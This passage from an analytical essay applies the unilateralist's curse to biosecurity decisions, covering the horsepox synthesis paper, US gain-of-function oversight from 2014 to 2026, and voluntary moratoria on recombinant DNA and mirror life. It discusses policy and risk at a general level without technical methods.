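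The committee's unanimity is weak evidence because its members relied heavily on the judgment of one field. McFadden told NPR that professional builders of synthetic genomes would consider the technical advance fairly minor. Endy, who is one of them, said the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do. A few more emails could have uncovered this disagreement before publication. Arturo Casadevall, a former member of the US biosecurity board who edits another journal, said that scientific expertise doesn't equip editors to judge how others might misuse a result, and called for a national board to advise them.

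Inglesby points out that even if several journals reject a paper over security concerns, another can still publish it. This is the problem of repeated attempts from the simple model. However, the two earlier rejections should not count as votes against release. Leading journals reject most papers, and they may have rejected this one because they agreed with Thiel that it contained little new. A shared record of each journal's reasons would have given the PLOS committee more information than the rejections alone.

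### Whether another procedure would have worked

Polling peers before the experiment would probably have helped most. If a few smallpox and security specialists had been asked whether the work was necessary, they would likely have mentioned the CDC's sample, and using it would have allowed much of the vaccine research to go ahead. A poll would also have been much safer than circulating the finished paper, because it would have disclosed a plan but no dangerous method.

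Staged disclosure happened by accident. Evans told the WHO committee about the result 14 months before the details appeared, and the journal *Science* brought it to wide attention in July 2017. There was time for a broader discussion, but nobody had the authority to make publication of the details depend on it. The letters to PLOS included one asking why the journal could not withhold some details during that discussion. Inglesby adds that Tonix could have kept studying horsepox as a vaccine without publishing how to make it. DiEuliis and Gronvall doubt that restricted publication is practical, because the attempt to share the H5N1 details only with approved experts failed.

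Lentzos prefers a strict default-to-abstain norm, under which funders, scientists and publishers would have to prove the absence of danger. That would have stopped the horsepox paper, but it would also stop much ordinary microbiology, because nobody can prove that a result will never be misused. Under Inglesby's more workable version, scientists would pursue work that could increase pandemic risks only if it had a clear benefit, and only after a special review. The horsepox work would have had difficulty meeting this standard, because a natural sample existed and the market for the vaccine was doubtful.

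### The gap for privately funded research

US rules on dual-use research applied to US institutions that received federal money for the life sciences. Tonix received none when it commissioned the work, so Koblentz concludes that the company had no legal duty to review the project for possible misuse. He worries that this exemption could attract the riskiest projects to private sponsors. The exempt share of research was also growing, and by 2013 the federal government paid for less than half of US basic research.

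Private funding also removes an earlier check. Federal agencies have other scientists review a proposal's merits before they fund it, but a company can commission the same work without such a review. Reviewers might have asked whether a natural sample of horsepox existed.

Closing this gap would not have been enough to catch the horsepox project. Berger and colleagues found that US biosecurity rules would not have applied even if an American laboratory had done the work, mainly because horsepox was not among the 15 agents the rules covered. The work also took place in Canada, where regulations in full force since December 2015 required institutions licensed to handle human pathogens to plan for dual-use risks. The University of Alberta had submitted a plan, but Koblentz states that the synthesis fell outside Canadian dual-use oversight too. Five years after the horsepox paper was published,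 Epstein (2023) still used the case in *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* to argue for closing the gap in oversight of private research, and the question remained relevant to the US policy of 2026.

### After publication

The WHO removed Evans from its smallpox committee in 2017, after he declared his relationship with Tonix. The paper stayed public, and the protests may have helped spread its message. Esvelt calls the episode an information hazard partly because the media coverage explained the implications to people who would never have read a virology paper. Critics who warn about a publication therefore face a smaller version of the author's dilemma, because their warnings can also spread hazardous information. Endy dealt with this by declining to say which parts of the paper he thought were new.

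In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had also synthesized vaccinia, the related virus used in smallpox vaccines. This time the news drew almost no reaction, as Koblentz (2020) complained in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*. Critics of the first experiment had feared that it would make this kind of work routine, and the lack of reaction is consistent with that.

There are other explanations. Many laboratories already work with vaccinia, so synthesizing it gave nobody access to a lost virus, and the horsepox paper had already disclosed the general approach. People could reasonably have objected to the first synthesis and not the second. The announcement also came as a new coronavirus was beginning to occupy epidemic researchers. Because the same company was responsible both times, the second synthesis is weak evidence of whether other laboratories had become more willing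 to do such work. A count of the groups that proposed similar projects before and after 2018, including those whose institutions turned them down, would be better evidence.

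## US rules on gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2026

US rules missed the horsepox project partly because it had no federal funding. Even when research is federally funded, reviewers can judge only the projects that someone sends them. Since 2014 the United States has adopted five sets of rules for gain-of-function research on pathogens, and an important difference between them is who identifies the risky projects.

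| Rules | What prompted them | Who picks out risky projects | Who decides | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Accidents at federal laboratories, after the H5N1 dispute | NIH staff | NIH | 21 projects stopped, 10 later exempted |
| Case-by-case review, December 2017 | The end of the pause | The funding agency | The agency, advised by a health department group | Three projects reviewed in about five years |
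| 2024 policy | Complaints that the 2017 rules caught too little | The investigator, then the institution | The funding agency | None, because an executive order overtook it |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Fear of laboratory accidents, heightened by Covid-19 | Grant holders and the NIH | NIH | 40 projects suspended |
| July 2026 policy | The 2025 order | The investigator, the institution and the funding agency | The agency, advised by a single government board | No published decisions known by early December 2026 |

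### The pause and the review that replaced it

In the summer of 2014, the CDC disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax and that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox also turned up on the NIH campus. On 17 October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked researchers with other funding to stop such experiments voluntarily.

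The 2014 funding pause was a default-to-abstain norm, enforced by withholding money. It had one advantage over most later rules because it named three kinds of virus, which let NIH staff search their own grant records for affected projects without waiting for investigators to come forward. The NIH exempted 10 of the 21 projects it had stopped, which suggests that the pause was too broad at first, but the NIH had also chosen to fund those projects and so may have been inclined to exempt them.

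The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing proposals case by case. A department group examined a project before the NIH funded it, but only if the NIH referred it. The reviews covered only pathogens that researchers had enhanced and that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt.

The group reviewed three projects in about five years. Two came from Fouchier and Kawaoka, the scientists behind the H5N1 papers, and the group approved both. The low number of referrals matters more than the approvals, because it means that the NIH was either funding very little work of this kind or failing to recognize it. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the framework gave agencies no standard for deciding when to "reasonably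 anticipate" a dangerous result, so nobody could say how many projects the group should have seen.

In one disputed case, the NIH relied on a grant holder both to argue that its work was safe and to report any danger. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, whether its planned experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they did not, but offered to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, and the NIH accepted. In 2021 the NIH said that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than expected and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth said it had reported the result in a 2018 progress report. The NIH also said these viruses were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have been its source.

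### Why self-referral restores the curse

The 2024 policy required investigators to judge first whether their own research fell within its categories. A committee at their institution then checked their answer. The federal funding agency decided after that, with a further departmental review for the most dangerous projects.

Self-referral is weak because the investigator most confident that a project is safe is the least likely to refer it. In the simple model, an investigator considering a project with a true value of −1 has a 15.9% chance of thinking it is worth doing. A board of five voting by majority would wrongly approve the project 3.1% of the time if it reviewed every case. If the investigator refers the project only when he thinks it is not worth doing, it goes ahead about 18.5% of the time, because the board never sees the cases in which he is wrongly confident and wrongly approves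 a few of the rest.

If five laboratories independently consider the same experiment, there is a 58% chance that at least one is confident enough to skip the review, the same as the chance of wrongful release with no review board. Making the board larger, wiser or more independent doesn't change this figure.

If investigators must refer any project unless they value it above +1, instead of above zero, the chance that one of the five skips the review falls to 11%. But half of good projects worth +1 also go to the board, compared with 16% with the threshold at zero. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how long they take.

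Review by the investigator's institution helps only if the committee's errors differ from the investigator's. Committee members may have the same training, and the institution benefits from the grant. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) cites research finding that high-status investigators often resist safety requirements. A university committee would find these investigators the hardest to overrule.

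Even conscientious investigators would have struggled to apply the 2024 policy. In October 2024, Gillum and his colleagues held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants supported the policy's aims but complained that it didn't define key terms and that agencies had given them no practical guidance. One said that people responsible for the policy "literally don't know how to apply this." Others expected institutions to interpret the same rules differently, which seems likely given how widely the experts in the iGEM experiment disagreed about what could count as dual-use research of concern.

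The policy was never properly tested, because President Trump signed an executive order superseding it on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect.

### What biosafety staff reported

The best evidence about practice inside institutions comes from a spring 2024 survey about the rules then in force. About half of those invited took part, giving 541 responses from biosafety and biosecurity professionals, 520 of whom worked in the United States. Many skipped questions, so the figures are rough.

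Some respondents did not know whether their workplace did the kinds of research that it was their job to oversee. Of the 407 who answered a question about research subject to the dual-use policy, 31% said their workplace did it and 12% did not know. Of the 361 who answered a question about research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, 17% said their workplace did it and 12% did not know.

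Sixty-three respondents is also far more than three federal reviews. The figures aren't directly comparable, because several respondents may have worked at the same institution, some of the work may have had no health department funding, and the respondents' idea of what "might" generate such a pathogen was probably broader than the official definition. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat the three reviews as a count of all risky research under way.

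Only 14% of respondents from institutions with one biosafety professional reported dual-use research, compared with 56% from institutions with five or more. Institutions that do more dangerous work probably hire more safety staff, but larger teams may also notice projects that a lone officer would miss. If so, the number of known hazards depends partly on how thoroughly institutions look for them.

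The survey gives some support to the second explanation. Larger teams were also more likely to review experiments outside the dual-use policy. Of respondents with the largest teams, 56% reported such reviews, compared with 20% of those working alone. Few respondents had much time for these reviews. Roughly 70% spent at least three-quarters of their time on biosafety, which mostly concerns accidents, while about 7% spent that much on biosecurity, which concerns theft and misuse. University staff rated funding for overseeing enhanced pathogens at 1.83 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the separate, legally required program on dangerous agents.

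Respondents rated the dual-use policy an average of 2.8 out of 5 for reducing risk, and the 2017 framework 2.65. These ratings are the opinions of people who had to operate the system, but they don't measure the accidents or misuse prevented.

### The 2025 order and the suspended projects

The executive order of 5 May 2025 returned to abstention but defined the research it covered much more broadly. The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) reproduces the NIH's wording, which defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility." The definition was not limited to three kinds of virus or to pathogens that could start a pandemic.

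Two days after the order, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it was dropping its plans to apply the 2024 policy and would stop accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also told grant holders to look for such research among their existing projects, so the order still relied partly on self-referral.

The NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But researchers often grow drug-resistant strains to learn how resistance develops, which may explain why so many of these projects attracted attention. The NIH also halted some antibody research that critics said had no direct connection to making pathogens more dangerous.

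The three totals (21 projects stopped in 2014, three reviewed after 2017 and 40 suspended in 2025) therefore depend mostly on how broadly each set of rules defined the danger and on who was looking for it. They are a poor measure of how much dangerous research there was. Some of the 40 suspensions were probably wrongful withholding, but nobody can tell how many without a published review of each project.

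### How the 2026 policy chooses what to review

The White House approved a permanent replacement on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers projects that meet two conditions. First, the project must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which can include an information hazard.

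A project that might meet this definition goes to a single government board, which decides only whether the project counts as dangerous, not whether dangerous research is worth the risk. The agency can then fund the project only if it does not count as dangerous. Board members come from fields such as microbiology, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security, and must have no conflicts of interest. The board should normally answer within 90 days and must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which would provide the first regular data on referrals.

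The route to the board still starts with the investigator, who must state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. Each possible answer has different consequences:

- If he says the work is dangerous gain-of-function research, he can't get federal money for it.
- If he says it is potentially dangerous, he and his institution must write a full risk–benefit assessment and a safety plan, then wait for the board.
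- If he says it is neither, he avoids all of this unless somebody disagrees.

Stricter treatment of referred projects gives investigators more reason not to refer them. The policy has several safeguards against this. An official at the institution must certify the application, and the funding agency must look for risky projects that the investigator missed. The board may also audit up to 25% of negative statements each year. An investigator or institution that violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years.

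Random audits would catch only some of the mistakes. In the example with five laboratories, auditing the full 25% would reduce the chance of an unreviewed bad project from 58% to 47%, even if auditors caught every bad project they examined. Auditors might also have to examine thousands of harmless proposals to find a few dangerous ones. The agency's own screening could catch more mistakes because it covers every proposal under consideration for funding, but an agency that wants to fund a project may share the investigator's optimism about it.

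The penalties are better suited to dishonesty than to the unilateralist's curse. The policy makes compliance relevant to payment under the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law that lets whistleblowers sue. A worried colleague could use that law against an investigator who knowingly hid a risk, but it is much less useful against one who sincerely believed his work was safe. Such an investigator also has little reason to fear an audit. The policy can also punish investigators for failing to recognize a danger, which might make them refer more borderline cases or avoid the subject.

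*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research, which makes the investigator's judgment more important. A list can miss something important, as the US list of 15 agents missed horsepox. But an optimist and a pessimist will usually agree on whether a virus is on a list, even when they disagree completely about whether an experiment could have serious consequences. Agencies could use both methods, by automatically referring all work on listed pathogens and using judgment only to add other projects.

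The policy mainly controls whether the government pays for an experiment, before there is any result to release. It covers publication in less detail. Journals "could consider" stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous research, but they don't have to.

### What had taken effect by December 2026

The ban on federal funding was in force by then, but the system for sorting borderline projects was not fully working. The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the board. One passage gave them 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance, but another allowed 180 days, which would move that deadline to 16 January 2027. Institutions also have until 16 January to set up their own review committees.

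Harvard Medical School's regulatory updates page, *Immediate*, which had entries as recent as 16 November, still advised researchers to watch for agency guidance. The NIH appears not to have published its guidance by early December, and there was no public sign of a decision by the new board.

This delay matters because, under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that the NIH flagged in 2025 remain paused until both the guidance and the board exist. The NIH started suspending projects under its *Implementation Update* of 18 June 2025, so by early December 2026 the pause had lasted about 17 months. It acted as a default-to-abstain norm that a laboratory could not lift by showing that its work was safe.

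### The dispute over the ban

The policy's defenders argue that some experiments are not worth doing under any safeguards. NIH's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy still allows the development of medical products and defences against biological weapons.

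There are serious arguments for a ban. Gillum and colleagues report in their review of the debate that some scholars believe no precautions can fully remove the risk of human error in high-containment laboratories, and that safer methods could provide many of the same benefits. A clear ban would also remove selection bias from federally funded work, because a prohibited experiment could not be approved however optimistic the investigator was. Virologists reply that safer substitutes often fail to show how a dangerous virus behaves.

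The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, thinks the policy will do more harm than good. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it warns that the policy's broad categories will impede the country's ability to handle infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, would rather invest in safer facilities and training. The society represents many of the affected scientists, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the tuberculosis suspensions make its concern plausible.

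Some critics of the policy's vague wording want stricter rules, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss as self-interest. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist and longtime critic of risky pathogen research, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that the policy could be implemented in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive." Gigi Gronvall, who had defended the publication of the horsepox paper, thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general.

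The text supports Lipsitch's point. According to a footnote, applying the definition of dangerous research involves weighing possible medical benefits against the harm. Two people could therefore agree about an experiment's risk but disagree about whether the ban covers it, because only one of them expects it to lead to a vaccine. If investigators decide for themselves whether the ban applies, the most optimistic one can still conclude that his own experiment is allowed.

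### Private funders and other countries

A ban on federal funding doesn't stop dangerous gain-of-function research paid for with other money. According to the policy, Congress would have to act to stop all such research in the United States. Institutions that receive federal life science funding must look for research of this kind paid for from other sources and report it each year, but the policy only encourages them to prevent it. A company with no federal funding doesn't have to report, although ignoring the policy could make it ineligible for federal money later.

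A new horsepox project could therefore still go ahead. The US government would probably refuse to fund it, because recreating an extinct pathogen is one of the seven outcomes, but Tonix itself paid for the original work, and Evans did it in Canada. Voluntary review is not a reliable substitute. In the 2024 survey, 27% of respondents at for-profit organizations said their workplace reviewed experiments outside the official dual-use rules, compared with 46% at public institutions. Only 44 people from for-profit organizations answered the question.

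The ban also excludes purely computational research, such as designing a more dangerous virus with software, unless it involves a foreign country or organization on the government's list of concerns. The policy would apply once somebody proposed using federal money to make the virus.

The government can set conditions for foreign laboratories that it funds, as it did for Fouchier's in Rotterdam, and the new policy requires agencies to check that oversight of these laboratories is adequate. The policy bars funding in countries of concern. But when the United States withdraws its money, it also loses the right to inspect the work or demand changes. Participants in the 2024 workshop feared that restrictions on federally funded research would push it into less regulated places in the United States and abroad.

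In the simple model, one country's restraint may achieve little. If ten countries could each fund a project with a true value of −1, and each judges it independently, there is an 82% chance that at least one will go ahead. If one country bans the work completely, the chance falls only to 79%. A US ban would probably have a larger effect, because the United States funds far more biological research than most countries and others may copy its rules. The effect would be smaller if scientists moved to a new funder.

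The US policy calls for a worldwide end to dangerous gain-of-function research, but no international body can enforce one. *Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik, 2026) describes oversight as "overwhelmingly national and fragmented." In November 2026, countries were negotiating a WHO system for sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them, and had not yet settled its biosecurity language.

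## Voluntary moratoria on recombinant DNA and mirror life

Government rules bind only the people whom a government funds or can punish. But scientists have sometimes agreed among themselves to hold back before any rule existed or anyone had caused harm. In 1974, they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, and in 2024, a group called on their colleagues not to create mirror life. Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in known living things.

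### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA research moves genetic material from one organism into another. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter promising to postpone two kinds of experiment and asking colleagues around the world to do the same. They feared that bacteria might acquire new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses, and then escape from a laboratory. Other work with the technique could continue. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique and were among the people best able to do the postponed experiments.

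The letter had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until an international meeting in February 1975. The main evidence is that nobody exposed a breach, but a laboratory could have continued the work unnoticed.

About 140 people attended the meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The historian Luis Campos calls it "incredibly messy and human" in Ornes (2026), *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, though it is often cited as a model of scientific self-government. Nobel laureates argued on both sides. Technical questions displaced any discussion of the people an accident might harm, and the participants got down to writing guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability.

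Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, while the most dangerous would have to wait. In June 1976 the NIH issued rules that sorted experiments by risk and tied them to levels of laboratory containment. This made it easier for scientists who disagreed about the danger to accept the same policy, since those who thought it imaginary could usually still do their experiments in a lab with stronger containment.

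James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, came to regret signing the 1974 letter. He complained that his colleagues were delaying research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers", and later said he would rather eat grams of bacteria carrying recombinant DNA than be licked by a neighbour's dog. Experience mostly supported his view of the danger, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. Withholding some of the research was therefore probably a mistake, but the pause itself delayed work by about seven months.

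### The call not to create mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) think the ability to do so is at least a decade away. They fear that immune systems and natural predators would largely fail to control such a bacterium, which could then spread and infect people, animals and plants.

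Five years earlier, in February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. No immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. The NSF then made two awards totalling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

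A few people had already noticed the danger, including chemists at Purdue University, who mentioned it briefly after another team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992. But when *Wired* asked about mirror pathogens in 2010, George Church, a Harvard geneticist who later signed the warning, at first replied that they couldn't infect us, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*.

Kevin Esvelt, who had consulted outside experts before publishing on gene drive, began studying the question after the foundation Open Philanthropy started funding his biosecurity research in 2019. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't reassure him, so he asked ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he knew, and they couldn't either. By late 2023 a larger group was asking specialists to disprove the hypothesis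 that mirror cells would threaten human existence. The group included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared in the NSF funding.

The scientists briefed governments before they told the public. They spoke to the White House, the US National Security Agency, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments, and research funders in Brazil, and they reached the Chinese government indirectly. Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* describes another confidential briefing, which Glass gave to a committee of synthetic biologists who deal with security a few weeks before publication.

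The article came out in *Science* on 12 December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. They recommended that nobody be allowed to try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders publicly refuse to support such work, unless "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted controls on certain components that would bring mirror bacteria much closer to being created. They asked for no new restrictions on other research into mirror-image molecules, some of which may become useful drugs.

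### What happened in 2025 and 2026

A British expert roundtable in January 2025 drew a similar distinction. The UK government's *Mirror life* separates individual mirror molecules from anything able to reproduce itself. In February, scientists returned to Asilomar, fifty years after the first meeting there. According to Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then joined the authors in a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester also held meetings.

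UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* argues for international guardrails well before anyone can make a mirror microbe. But these bodies can't forbid the work. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reported at the end of July that governments had not yet set out policy responses. At that point, the moratorium still depended mainly on scientists and their funders.

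Some scientists think the alarm is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with ordinary ones. He told Ornes that the threat was "about position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity, though he wants the discussion to continue. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology and security, told Zadeh that biosecurity was becoming "the boy who cried wolf" and that hypothetical threats distract from measurable ones.

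Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has the most at stake because his laboratory is trying to make a mirror-image version of the cell's protein-making machinery, which might produce drugs more efficiently. Adamala would stop before that point because she thinks having the machinery would leave too short a path to a living mirror organism. Zhu thinks the gap is much larger and considers a broad moratorium on early research premature.

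A two-day workshop in September 2025 didn't settle the matter and wasn't meant to. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a range of views on whether a mirror organism could survive in nature, and one participant's judgment that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing. Almost nobody at these meetings defended a plan to build mirror bacteria, but participants disagreed about how far short of that research should stop.

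### Why scientists kept to the agreements

When each agreement began, few groups were able to break it, and many of those most likely to do so had helped write it. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit set up to address the risk, told the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours that everyone who had previously said they wanted to make mirror life now opposed it. Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research with that goal had stopped. Both accounts come from campaigners, but the field is so small that they would probably have heard of any project conducted openly.

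A mirror life project would also be difficult to hide. Smith cites estimates that creating mirror life from current knowledge would cost $500 million to $1 billion, and a team spending that much would need suppliers, staff and a sponsor. Recombinant DNA research was far cheaper, but academic scientists in 1974 depended on grants and publications, so a laboratory that broke the pause could not easily have taken credit for its results. The biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos calls funders and publishers "the real levers of scientific careers" for this reason. She suspects that some gain-of-function work continued out of sight during the US funding pause, because a burst of papers appeared soon after the pause ended.

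Gene-edited babies show how a norm can fail when these conditions are missing. Scientists broadly agreed that nobody should attempt them yet, but the tools were cheap and widely available, and in 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had gone ahead. He had expected to win a Nobel Prize but went to prison for three years. Smith concludes that a norm is not enough if it lets people get to the point where they could do what it forbids.

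Restraint also required little sacrifice at first. The 1974 pause postponed some experiments for months, while the 2024 call asked people not to do something they couldn't yet do. Adamala and colleagues saw few benefits in mirror bacteria that other methods couldn't provide. Zhu would have to give up much more if the restrictions were extended to his work, so compliance would be hardest to maintain there.

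The agreements differ most in how they could end. The 1974 pause was to last until a planned meeting, where people with different views could all expect a decision. The flu researchers' 2012 pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year. The mirror life moratorium has a standard of evidence for ending it, but nobody has the authority to say when that standard has been met. Critics also fear that the decisive evidence could come only from experiments the moratorium rules out. Its supporters answer that researchers can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules without building an organism. Such studies would help, but they might never persuade someone who thinks even a small remaining risk is unacceptable.

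The longer a voluntary moratorium lasts, the more likely someone is to break it, even if most people respect it. Suppose five groups could break a moratorium, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one breaks it is about 3% over seven months but 78% over 30 years. Falling costs would also increase the number of groups able to break it. Mirror life will therefore need rules that outlast the present agreement among scientists, and RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that those rules would have to include China.

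### Whether the consultation was a peer poll

The consultation had the right mix of people for a peer poll. It included researchers who hoped to make a mirror organism, as well as immunologists and ecologists who could judge the danger but had no ambition to make one. Many were sceptical of the danger at first. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, initially thought the immune system could make antibodies against molecules of any shape, but changed his mind after considering the earlier steps needed to trigger antibody production.

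Adamala and Glass also had good reason to look for a mistake in the argument, because finding one would have let them continue research they had spent years preparing. Their agreement went against their own interests, which makes it stronger evidence than the PLOS committee's support for the horsepox paper.

The organizers did not collect opinions independently. Esvelt persuaded Relman, who consulted people he knew, and later participants heard the case from colleagues who already believed it. There is no published count of how many people the group asked or how many remained unconvinced. The 38 names on the article are therefore not the result of a vote, since anyone who disagreed would not have signed.

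The later signatures add little evidence of danger. If the signers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, 38 signers would provide as much evidence as 1.95 independent judges, and 96 would provide as much as 1.98. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but the signers relied on much the same technical analysis and had a funder in common. According to *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, Open Philanthropy supported both Esvelt's early research and the report itself, then helped to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The Fund requested the National Academies workshop. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel in Geneva, raises the question of whose worldviews are shaping the agenda, though public agencies that liked the idea had funded the original science too.

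A sealed poll held too early could have done worse than the consultation. If the NSF had taken sealed votes at the 2019 workshop, they would probably have shown nearly unanimous support for mirror bacteria. Everyone there had overlooked the same problem, and it took years of argument with people from other fields to identify it. The consultation worked mainly as deliberation, which suits an error that a whole field shares. It would have been more convincing if the organizers had recorded everyone's opinions before and after, including those of people who declined to sign.

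### Whether the warning was itself a release

Publishing the warning about mirror life also released hazardous information. The warning identified a kind of organism that might be catastrophic, and the technical report discussed how feasible it was to create. Anyone in the consultation could have publicized the idea on their own, so each new participant was another potential unilateralist.

The authors recognized that their warning could also help malicious groups, and they explained why they published it anyway. Well-intentioned scientists were already working towards mirror bacteria and couldn't avoid a danger they didn't know about. A malicious group would probably need many skilled people and a large budget, so the warning gave it little immediate help. The authors therefore thought it safest to publish while the technical barriers were still high.

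This is a good argument, and the way they acted on it largely avoided the unilateralist's curse. A large group made the decision together after releasing the information in stages to specialists and governments, any of whom could have objected. The basic idea had also been public since the 1990s. The case is weakest on how much detail to publish. Critics needed a long analysis to check the argument, but a short warning might have been enough to stop the NSF and other funders.

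The warning's effect is hard to judge so far. It apparently ended open work towards mirror bacteria, and most of the public took little notice. Even at a large synthetic biology event in Paris in October 2025, most of the audience at a panel on mirror life had heard little or nothing about it. But if the publicity gave somebody a dangerous idea, there might be no sign of it for decades.

### The case for defying one's peers

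Both moratoria asked individuals to defer to a group, and groups have often been wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much recognized progress came from "mavericks, dissidents, and visionaries" whom their contemporaries opposed. If Daniel Ellsberg had followed their principle and imagined a vote among everyone with access to the Pentagon Papers, he would presumably have lost the vote and never revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was.

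*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the 2013 version of the founding paper, which acknowledged that the principle of conformity could have required Galileo to stop defending the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. The essay adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, who wanted his fellow doctors to wash their hands before delivering babies, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It concludes that a general rule against acting alone would slow progress nearly everywhere, so anyone who wants caution should have to point to a specific harm.

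Correlated errors make this objection stronger. Suppose a result is worth +1, but five colleagues share a prejudice that makes it look like −1 to a typical member of the group. A majority vote would release it only 3.1% of the time, compared with 58% if any of them could act alone. When everyone shares a mistake, the outlier may be the only person who is right, and that person is the first to give way under a norm of deference. A commenter on the essay adds that groups need members who seriously consider that the group may be wrong, or there will be no independent opinions to combine.

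Bostrom and colleagues' reply about remembered successes is reasonable but doesn't settle the question, because nobody has counted both the successes and the failures. They mention one failure, Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859 in the belief that a few could do little harm. They also suggest that the successes may have been rarer but more extreme than the failures, in which case their total benefit could still outweigh the harm. With dangerous pathogens, however, the most extreme outcomes are likely to be bad, which is a better reason for caution than faulty memory.

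They also suggest that the imaginary electorate could be wider. Many outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg's leak, even if his colleagues would not. A wider electorate suits his case because, as another commenter points out, many of the people with access were involved in what the papers exposed. But a wider vote in Galileo's day would probably have gone against him too. A would-be unilateralist could also imagine whichever electorate agrees with him. To prevent this, he would have to choose the voters before guessing their views, and include the people who would suffer if he were wrong.

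"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also replies that the curse may once have usefully offset other pressures on dissenters. It defends conformity only where the curse is stronger than whatever already holds people back. This is the paper's best reply, but it means that the case for conformity has to be judged field by field. In the horsepox case, money and credit for being first favoured publication. In mirror biology, the pressure may now hold researchers back, since a young scientist who doubts the danger could lose funders by testing whether it is real.

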